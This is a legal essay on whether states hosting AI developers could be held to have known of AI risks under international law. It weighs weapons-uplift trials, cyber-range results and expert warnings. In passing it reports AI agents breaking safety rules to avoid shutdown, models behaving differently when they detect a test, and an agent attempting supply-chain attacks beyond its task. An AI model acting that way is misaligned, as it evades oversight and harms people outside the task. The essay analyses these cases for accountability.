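In a trial described in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model, without its safeguards, scored 63%. The groups were small, and drafting a plan is very different from carrying it out. Anthropic concluded only that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, and released it with stricter safeguards.

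Other companies made similar decisions. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted three leading developers that had strengthened their safeguards because testing could not rule out that their models would help people make biological weapons. The report updates a review that independent experts write for governments.

The evidence from laboratories is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted the main steps of building a virus from its genetic material. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance. Both trials used models from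 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so neither result settles how much a current model could help a novice.

According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the next edition of the experts' review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), left substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making such weapons. Part of the uncertainty comes from the law. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, researchers who study how AI could help with weapons, or publish what they find, are said to risk inadvertently violating national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Much of the relevant data is also classified.

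These obstacles hardly affect a host state's government, which has staff with security clearances, holds the classified data, and can authorise the experiments. When public evidence is thin, a university may be excused for not knowing whether a model could help make a pathogen, but the United States has little excuse.

### Mythos Preview: what Anthropic reported

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a program that many others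 use to handle video, although automated tools had run the faulty line five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine. Anthropic reported these flaws to the software's maintainers, who fixed them.

Anthropic withheld the model from general sale. It gave access, with up to $100 million in free usage, to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. It warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". It also disclosed "ongoing discussions" with US officials about what the model could do in attack and defence.

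When a company says its own product is too dangerous to sell, the claim also advertises the product. Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back, but it gained a great deal of attention and used the announcement to argue that America and its allies must keep their lead in AI. A court would want to know whether anyone without a stake in the claim agreed that the model was dangerous.

The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates finding a weakness in software from writing the code that exploits it. An attacker needs both skills, and Anthropic had presented them together.

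On exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no gap between the two models, partly because they were using results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because strong models scored near the maximum on several older tests, which hid differences between them.

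The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's partners were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that its maintainers had already checked with several other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that its predecessors were too, and that its main advantages here were fewer false alarms and more accurate judgements of which flaws were serious.

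A host state would gain little by citing this review to argue that the April announcement was exaggerated. If older models could already find flaws on this scale, the risk existed before April and came from products that anyone could buy. The review helps the state more on the separate issue of what a reasonable government should have done, because restricting one model prevents less harm if several others, including small ones that anyone can download, can do part of the same work.

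### The British government's tests

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell. It reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

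The institute's network had no security staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The test could also understate the danger, because the model was still improving when it reached the spending limit. The model failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a system that runs physical equipment. By May a newer version had cleared that range too, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and Epoch AI puts its record at three completions in ten attempts. Cooling Tower is the British test that comes closest to physical damage, which matters because the 2001 articles cover only harm through physical consequences.

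The institute then spent five months designing a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range followed many of the best practices for defending a network and had no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had broken in without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, typically in about 15 hours and for $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

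The findings have limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error had given the model a head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class.

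A test run with a model's safeguards switched off is still relevant under the no-harm rule, because it measures the capabilities that the safeguards must block and that a thief could use if he stole the model. It does not measure what an ordinary customer can do, and a claimant would be wrong to present it that way.

### Loss of control, and models that notice the test

Published evidence about loss of control is harder to interpret than cyber range results. Cyber ranges measure what a model can do when told to attack, while loss of control concerns what a model does that nobody asked for. Gooding, writing for the security company Socket, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests found the model exceeding the limits of its tasks. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs depend on, so the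 damage can spread to people the attacker did not target.

The most precise numbers concern models that recognise a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator examine transcripts of the model's behavioural audits with tools for reading its internal states. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema criticises the system card for not estimating how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

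Other evidence conflicts on whether tests make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), describes a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when one added line mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor (57% against 53%). The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that a test can make a model look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, reports the reverse for agents that meet a warning or a restriction in the middle of a long task. All six models studied behaved less safely in tests than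 in comparable real use. Their behavior depended on what they guessed the test was for, and merely telling them that they were in a test changed little.

Neither result identifies a way for a model to harm people abroad, so neither is evidence of a risk from a given activity in the Commission's sense. Their main legal effect is to weaken the host state's defence. A state that tested a model and found nothing would normally have a good defence against the claim that it ought to have known of the risk. That defence is weaker once the developer has published evidence that the model changes its behaviour when it detects a test, because a careful government would then look for other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

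### Whose knowledge the findings prove

The table applies the legal test to each finding, with the United States as the host state.

| Finding | Particular danger or risk? | Who published it | What it can prove the United States knew | Harm abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 weapons-planning trial, 2025 | A risk from a kind of model, roughly measured | Developer | Constructive knowledge at most | Yes, since infections spread |
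| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | One identified model and many identified flaws, but no attack | Developer, then the British government | Actual knowledge of whatever Anthropic told officials; constructive knowledge of the rest | Yes, since the same software runs everywhere |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Two identified models, and a simulated victim | British government | Constructive knowledge, at least | Yes, since an attacker can be in any country |
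| Test awareness, November 2026 | Neither; it makes other tests less reliable | Developer | Constructive knowledge at most | Not by itself |

None of these findings describes an attack in progress, so none clearly meets the standard the Court applied to Albania. All except the last could meet the looser test of risk, if the no-harm rule extends to AI.

Of the four, the Mythos row helps a claimant most. Anthropic's announcement shows that US officials were discussing the model by 7 April, two months before the government applied export controls to its successors. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* also mentions briefings for the American and British governments and a 244-page system card. Nobody has published what the officials heard, but they probably heard at least as much as the public.

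Britain's results are actual knowledge for Britain but not for the United States. However, the institute published them, and a careful American government would read an ally's tests of American models. The same reasoning applies to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government published. Britain and China nominated members of its panel and the United States did not, but American officials could still read the report.

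The American government's publications on Chinese models also show some of what it knows about American ones. In July 2026 CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed another Chinese model well below the most recent frontier models on the two institutes' tests. Such comparisons require scores for the stronger models. CAISI is a state organ, so by July the United States actually knew how well at least one American model could hack, and that model had completed half the steps in the British network attack. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners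 so that the government could assess the model's capabilities.

The same documents would be evidence against China, because Beijing could easily learn from them what two Chinese companies' models can do. Z.ai had already published the weights of its model.

### A capability is not a probability

A host state's lawyers would object that none of these tests measures how likely harm is. To cause harm with a model's ability, someone has to want to use it, get past the safeguards, and beat defenders who were absent from the simulation. For several months the record supported this objection. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

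To illustrate what an evaluation adds, suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a capable group attempts a disastrous attack in a given year, a 1 in 10 chance that it gets past the safeguards, a 3 in 10 chance that the model can carry the attack through, and a 1 in 10 chance that the defenders fail to stop it. The chance of disaster is then 3 in 10,000. A cyber range test helps estimate only the third figure, so the objection is right that it cannot establish the overall risk alone. But if the model lacked this ability, the third figure would be close to zero, and so would the chance of disaster, whatever the other figures were. Once the ability appears, the government has to estimate a risk that was previously negligible.

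The International Law Commission's definition of risk, which also covers unlikely disasters, supports this reply. It is based on what a properly informed observer would know, which includes the test result and also the facts that criminals attack hospitals, that people find ways around safeguards, and that rival developers tend to catch up within months.

Events later in 2026 support this, since a well-informed observer had reason to foresee the rise in attacks before the figures showed it. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it "highly likely" that AI would increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. On 3 November its chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*), although experts had not yet seen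 exploitation increase in step with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later the centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The rise is good evidence of a risk of significant harm, such as a crippled company or a hospital that has to turn patients away, but not of a coming catastrophe. The centre stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and that the tools gave them no new abilities. A claimant alleging a risk of mass death would have to rely on the other end of the Commission's range, a low probability of disaster, and on the tests that come closest to it, such as Cooling Tower.

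The reply is weaker for biology, because the tests have not established the capability. Anthropic could not rule it out, and the laboratory trial found no clear effect. A claimant would therefore struggle to prove that the United States *knew* of a risk that its models would help someone make a pathogen. But a developer's inability to rule out such help after testing is a plausible indication of risk, and under the Court's climate opinion a state with the means to investigate may not disregard such an indication. If the American government never followed up the 2025 results with its own tests, that failure would be easier to prove than its knowledge of the risk.

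## Warnings from experts and governments, and how disagreement counts

A government can learn of a danger from a warning, without running any tests. Researchers, UN officials, company chiefs and ministers have warned about AI, sometimes in one alarming sentence and sometimes in a detailed account of how a real system went wrong. Judges have had to decide how much such warnings count in two other settings, a landfill in Istanbul and climate change.

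### The report on the Ümraniye tip

From the early 1970s four Istanbul districts dumped their household waste on a hillside in Ümraniye, and people built unauthorised homes below it. In 1991 the Ümraniye district council, which was preparing to sue the city council and the other districts over the tip, asked a local court to appoint experts. The experts, a professor of environmental engineering, a land registry official and a forensic doctor, reported on 7 May that people were living fifty metres from the refuse and that the tip had no means of preventing a methane explosion. They warned that the damage could be very substantial and wrote "May God preserve us". The methane exploded on 28 April 1993. The refuse buried about ten homes, and 39 people died.

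In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. The judges called the availability of practical information about the threat "a decisive factor". The experts' report had named the gas, the site, the missing equipment and the people at risk, so it was clear what to do. The judges thought a gas-extraction system installed in time could have been effective without straining the state's resources.

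The judges also traced who had received the report. The four councils had it by 27 May 1991. The governor of Istanbul learned of it on 7 June, and the Prime Minister's Environment Office on 18 June. Turkish regulations already dealt with methane, so the judges thought it "impossible" that the departments that ran the tip had not known of the risk, even without the report. The other authorities knew of it, at the latest, from the day they received the report.

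Three of the councils had asked the local court to set the report aside because the experts had drawn it up without their knowledge. The complaint had some basis, since a rival council had commissioned the report as evidence for a lawsuit. But the councils' lawyers never pursued it, and the Strasbourg judges suspected rivalry between the councils or "delaying tactics". Later experts confirmed the findings. A government therefore gains little by attacking a warning's origins unless it can show that the warning was wrong.

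The judgment also loosens the Osman test, under which the police must act on a real and immediate risk to an identified individual. In the Turkish case, a risk to "a number of persons" living near the tip was enough. The judges called the risk immediate although nearly two years passed between the report and the explosion, because the gas was there the whole time and could have exploded on any day. A host state that dismisses an AI risk as remote in time would have to answer that reasoning. It could still reply that the Turkish authorities knew which hillside was dangerous and whose homes stood under it.

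### The judges and the climate scientists

The climate case involved a far larger body of experts. In the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the judges relied primarily on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member countries. Its experts review thousands of papers every five to seven years and rate their confidence in many of their findings. Government representatives then go through the summary for policymakers line by line. Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, adds that the judges met a group of IPCC authors before the hearings, which probably increased their confidence in the science.

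An IPCC summary is much stronger evidence of what governments know than a warning is, because their delegates review it line by line. A government can't later claim it was never told about rising seas if its own delegates reviewed the sentence describing them. The states and organisations that took part in the case also agreed that the IPCC's reports were the best available science, so the judges didn't have to choose between conflicting scientific views.

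The opinion links the strength of the duty to the strength of the evidence. Where "generally recognized scientific evidence" shows that significant harm is highly probable, all states must meet a more demanding standard of diligence. Where reliable evidence shows a risk of significant harm, a state must take appropriate measures and should not delay them because the science is uncertain. Where there are only plausible indications of a risk, a state still may not disregard them. On this scheme, weak agreement among experts reduces a state's duty but does not remove it.

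A claimant in an AI case should not rely too heavily on the lowest of these levels. The judges took it from the 2011 seabed opinion, but they did not need it for their conclusions about the climate, where the evidence was overwhelming. No court has yet used that level to hold a state responsible for ignoring a danger that serious scientists dispute.

The opinion does help with timing. Jutta Brunnée points out in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that, according to the judges, a failure to act may be wrongful "whether that act causes harm or not". The road case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua had suggested otherwise. If the same holds for AI, an injured state need not wait for a disaster before asking how a government responded to warnings, although it would need to prove harm to get compensation.

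### How specific the AI warnings are

The most famous AI warning is also one of the vaguest. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It got attention because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. It gave governments very little notice, since it did not describe any activity or explain how extinction might come about. Turkey would have had a much better defence if the Ümraniye experts had written only that Istanbul's waste could be catastrophic.

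Other appeals have the same weakness. An open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI, and no pause followed. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* (2025) describes a call by Nobel laureates, former heads of state and others for binding international rules, including a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The proposed ban at least identifies a danger, though one that governments and their armed forces, not AI developers, would create.

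On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. According to *ООН* (2026), in which the Russian legal news agency RAPSI summarises a Reuters report, he wanted reliable safety guarantees before it was too late and asked the states that host the leading developers to agree on common limits. His description of the danger was as general as the 2023 sentence, but unlike its signatories, he told host states that the problem was theirs to deal with.

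The UN's scientific panel has come much closer to the standard of the Ümraniye report. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), created by the General Assembly the year before, published a preliminary assessment. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own, will not violate instructions. The missing guarantee alone proves little, since no engineer can guarantee that a bridge will never fall. But the panel also reported growing evidence of agents violating instructions, including laboratory cases in which they broke safety rules to avoid being shut down. It wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

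In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the release that accompanied the panel's brief, quotes its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio. He said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, was able to act on that goal, and met nothing in its surroundings to stop it. All three conditions, he said, had now occurred together outside the laboratory. The panel blamed lapses in basic security, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It added that a local failure could spread across national borders.

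The panel went beyond general alarm by identifying an activity (training agents by current methods), a way it could cause harm, and a route by which the harm could reach other countries. Under the 2001 articles on prevention, that is most of what a government has to know. The panel gave no probability and expressly declined to predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat that uncertainty as reassuring. A claimant could use the September brief with some confidence to show that a state had notice of a risk of significant harm, but with much less confidence to show notice of a risk of mass death.

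### Who gave the warnings and who heard them

The UN chose the 40 members of its AI panel from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to Shein (2026) in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. Two come from the United States and two from China. The members describe their July report as "a broad consensus" and do not expect every member to endorse every point. Unlike the IPCC, the panel produces reports without government approval. Its disclaimer states that members serve in a personal capacity and that the report does not represent the official view of any government. The United States can therefore say that none of its officials approved the report.

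Critics have also attacked the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. It isn't obvious how such ties would affect the panel's findings. A donor with money in OpenAI might want gentle criticism, or might profit from the impression that the company's products are immensely powerful. The Turkish case suggests that a court would probably ask whether other experts confirmed the findings. The *International AI Safety Report* and the developers' own test results support a good deal of what the panel wrote about agents.

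Company leaders have a more obvious interest in giving warnings. By the time Türk spoke, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already warned of human extinction from AI. Such warnings advertise the product, and they may encourage rules that only large companies can afford. A warning deserves more weight when the person giving it loses something by acting on it. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Such measures lose a company money, although a delay of a few weeks is a modest sacrifice and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

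The companies' warnings also differ from everyone else's because their leaders have seen results that outsiders have not. A government that reads Amodei's essay learns that the person best placed to know is worried enough to stop work for a while. The essay does not explain what is dangerous about Anthropic's next model, but the government can ask him for details. Under the climate opinion's duty to actively pursue scientific information, a capable government that never asked would have trouble pleading ignorance.

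Who received a warning may matter more than who signed it. Governments might overlook an open letter on a website, but they could hardly overlook a briefing to the UN Security Council. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre 2026), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, records that Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue briefed the Council on 23 September. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The United States, China, Britain and France are permanent members of the Council, and their diplomats are state organs whose job includes reporting what they hear. Those governments had actual knowledge of the warning that day, just as the Istanbul councils had actual knowledge of the methane report on 27 May 1991.

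This does not prove that they actually knew of the danger, because a government may receive a warning, study it and reasonably conclude that it is mistaken. In the Turkish case nobody did this. When António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, launched the panel's July report, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know", according to UN News (2026). This goes too far as a statement of law, since he cannot speak for the governments concerned and a warning is only part of the proof. But it is a fair comment on the excuse that no one had told them about the subject.

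### Governments' own statements

The day after an official inquiry into the Ümraniye explosion finished its preliminary work, the district council issued a press release saying "We knew it and were expecting it" and accusing the city council, the ministries and the government of having known too. The council was attacking its rivals, but all these bodies were organs of Turkey, so each accusation was evidence from one part of the state that another part had known.

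In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice called statements by high-ranking officials that were unfavourable to their own state "a form of admission". The judges look at how a statement became public, giving more weight to an official publication than to a newspaper or a book, and check whether they are reading the original or a translation. In a later case between the Congo and Uganda, the Court also preferred evidence given at the time by people with direct knowledge.

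Only a state's own representatives can make an admission for it, so statements by Guterres or Türk don't count. Governments have made several statements that might. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, mention one of the earliest, a speech to the UN General Assembly in which Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, repeated the extinction statement almost word for word.

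| Official statement | What the government acknowledged | State it can count against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dowden's UN speech, September 2023 | A risk of extinction from AI | Britain | Borrowed words, with no mechanism |
| President Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023 | Some models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, or evade human control | United States | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
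| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | 28 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | No estimate of probability |
| America's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The most powerful systems may pose new risks in cyberattacks and the development of weapons | United States | Concerned with American national security |
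| Declaration led by Finland and Norway, September 2026 | AI must stay under human control | The 22 countries that adopted it | An aim, more than a statement of fact |
| Prime Minister Burnham's statement, 30 November 2026 | AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction | Britain | A prediction |

A defending government would object that an admission concerns a fact, whereas most of these statements concern something that might happen. The objection succeeds if the claimant uses them to prove that AI is dangerous, because ministers are not scientists and often get predictions wrong. But under the no-harm rule, the state's awareness of the risk is itself one of the facts in dispute, and the statements are evidence of that awareness. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, is very good evidence that the American, Chinese and British governments thought in November 2023 that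 frontier models could cause a catastrophe, even though it is poor evidence that the models could do so.

The declaration is also specific, despite its ceremonial tone. The signatories wrote about the most capable general-purpose models, mentioned both deliberate misuse and failures of control, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They called many of the risks "inherently international", acknowledging that the harm could cross borders. They gave no probability, but in the same week Britain and the United States announced institutes to test AI models, and governments seldom set up new bodies to study risks they consider negligible.

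A sceptical judge might notice that the declaration's signatories gave up nothing by signing it. Britain had organised the summit to show leadership on AI safety, so acknowledging the danger reflected well on it, and the Court has less reason to trust an admission that was not unfavourable to the state when it was made. The AI Action Plan is more persuasive because the Trump administration wrote it to speed up American AI and had strong reason to play down the dangers. The plan nevertheless referred to "the risks present in American frontier models" as a preview of what foreign adversaries would soon possess.

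The plan also counts against an argument that a lawyer for the United States might make, that the country stopped believing what it signed at Bletchley when the president changed. Biden's order required companies to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. A few weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A state may revise its view of a risk when it gets better evidence, but an election is not evidence about AI, and within six months the new president's officials wrote much the same worries about weapons and cyberattacks into the plan. The government's joint statement on cryptography of 2 December 2026 and its June export controls are later evidence of the same kind.

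At the General Assembly in September 2026, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Rejecting such a scheme doesn't amount to denying the danger, because a government can think a risk is serious and still want to handle it alone. The no-harm rule does not require a state to join a treaty or an agency, but a state that insists on handling a risk alone has little ground to object if other states ask how it is doing so.

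Andy Burnham's statement counts directly only against Britain, which hosts Google DeepMind. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. After 30 November, Britain would find it hard to argue that it had never considered loss of control. A claimant against the United States could use the statement only indirectly, as evidence that a close ally with access to much of the same information took the possibility seriously.

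### Does disagreement among experts defeat knowledge?

Many experts doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, and surveys show that opinions vary widely. In one of the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe outcome, at 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. About two-thirds still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and they answered in 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

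Surveys of experts are easy to misread. Druzin and his co-authors cite one from 2022 in which over a third of researchers in language technology thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher, but that figure seems to come from a different survey. The researchers in language technology only had to say whether they agreed that such a catastrophe was plausible, which is a much weaker claim. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have reason to acquire power and avoid being switched off. Some of the disagreement among experts may therefore come from people who have not heard the arguments.

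A court should give little weight to how many experts take each side, because the International Law Commission's properly informed observer would examine the experts' reasons. In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina and Uruguay presented experts who contradicted each other, and the judges examined the data themselves instead of concluding that the facts could not be known.

Disagreement among experts can lower a government's estimate of a risk without making the risk negligible. Suppose a government consults 100 experts about a possible AI catastrophe. Forty put the chance at 10%, forty at 1% and twenty at zero, so the average is 4.4%. If the government decides that the forty most worried experts exaggerate tenfold, the average falls to 0.8%. The government cannot claim to know which average is right, but for a disaster that could kill millions of people, even 0.8% is well within what the Commission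 meant by a low probability of disastrous harm. To reach a negligible figure, the government would have to be almost certain that eighty of the hundred experts were wrong.

A defending state would answer, with some justification, that averaging guesses only produces another guess. If the eighty experts could not explain how the catastrophe might happen, their estimates would give a properly informed observer no reason to believe in it. The content of the disagreement therefore matters more than its size. Experts who accept that AI agents can escape control but argue about how often or how soon disagree only about a probability, while those who think the mechanism does not exist dispute that there is a risk at all. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has dismissed the existential danger outright, and a state could cite him to argue that the warning has no basis. That argument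 has become harder to make, at least about the lesser forms of loss of control, since the UN panel reported that some agents break safety instructions in practice.

The most careful recent sceptics belong to the group that disputes speed and likelihood. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results are easy to check and how well it does on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

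If they are right, a catastrophe is less likely and further off than the extinction statement implies, and governments will have more time to see it coming. A host state could fairly cite them against a claim that it knew disaster was highly probable. Citing them would do little to show that it knew of no risk, because they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and so accept that those risks exist. They would be more useful to the state in arguing about what counts as a reasonable effort. A government persuaded by their analysis might spend its money on helping hospitals and power companies withstand attacks, and restrict developers only lightly. Under the no-harm rule, it would then have to explain how that protects people in other countries, perhaps by sharing warnings and software fixes with them.

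A state that relies on scientific doubt would do better to cite the American sewage case behind the Trail Smelter standard of proof. New York lost that case because the experts were divided. But New York wanted a ban, and a duty to investigate a risk requires far less of a state than a duty to prohibit an activity. Disagreement among experts is a reason to investigate. A rich state that had commissioned its own tests and found the sceptics more convincing would have a strong defence. A state that cited the disagreement but did nothing to resolve it would have a weaker one, because it could have reduced the uncertainty.

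The UN panel calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they take consequential decisions, but by the time it exists it may be too late to act. The panel also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so they cannot settle the disagreement themselves. The United States, which according to the panel has about 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, is in a better position to do so than anyone else.

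### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states must regulate AI now, even though scientists have reached no consensus on the probability that it will cause human extinction. They hold that experts generally agree the probability is not zero, and extinction would be irreversible. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment, and they base the duty to regulate on it together with the right to life in human-rights law.

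Their argument would make it much easier for a claimant to show that a state knew enough, since the state would need to know little more than that the danger is possible. It would also avoid the dispute over whether the no-harm rule covers non-environmental harm.

The weakest step is from "not zero" to a duty. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, asked a court in Hawaii to stop it because it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. No physicist could have proved that the chance was exactly zero, but cosmic rays had produced similar collisions for billions of years without harm, so there was no good reason to expect any. A duty that arises from any probability above zero would cover the collider as well as AI, along with nearly everything else people have feared. The seabed judges asked for *plausible indications*, which is a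 higher threshold. AI meets it better than the collider did because of the test results and the panel's findings, the kind of evidence Druzin and his co-authors hoped not to depend on.

Druzin and his co-authors also take precaution further than the International Court of Justice has, though they acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours remain debated. In its climate opinion, the Court wrote that the precautionary approach, "where applicable", guides states in deciding how much diligence they owe. The approach is therefore a way of measuring an existing duty, and a claimant would still have to establish the duty itself.

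Samantha Besson identified a difficulty with relying on the right to life, which is that human-rights duties normally protect only people under the state's effective control. This difficulty partly disappears for extinction, because a catastrophe that kills everyone kills the host state's own residents, and a government that protected them from it would protect foreigners as well. The argument is weaker for a smaller disaster, such as an attack that cripples hospitals on another continent and leaves the host state untouched, which is the kind of harm the no-harm rule was made to address.

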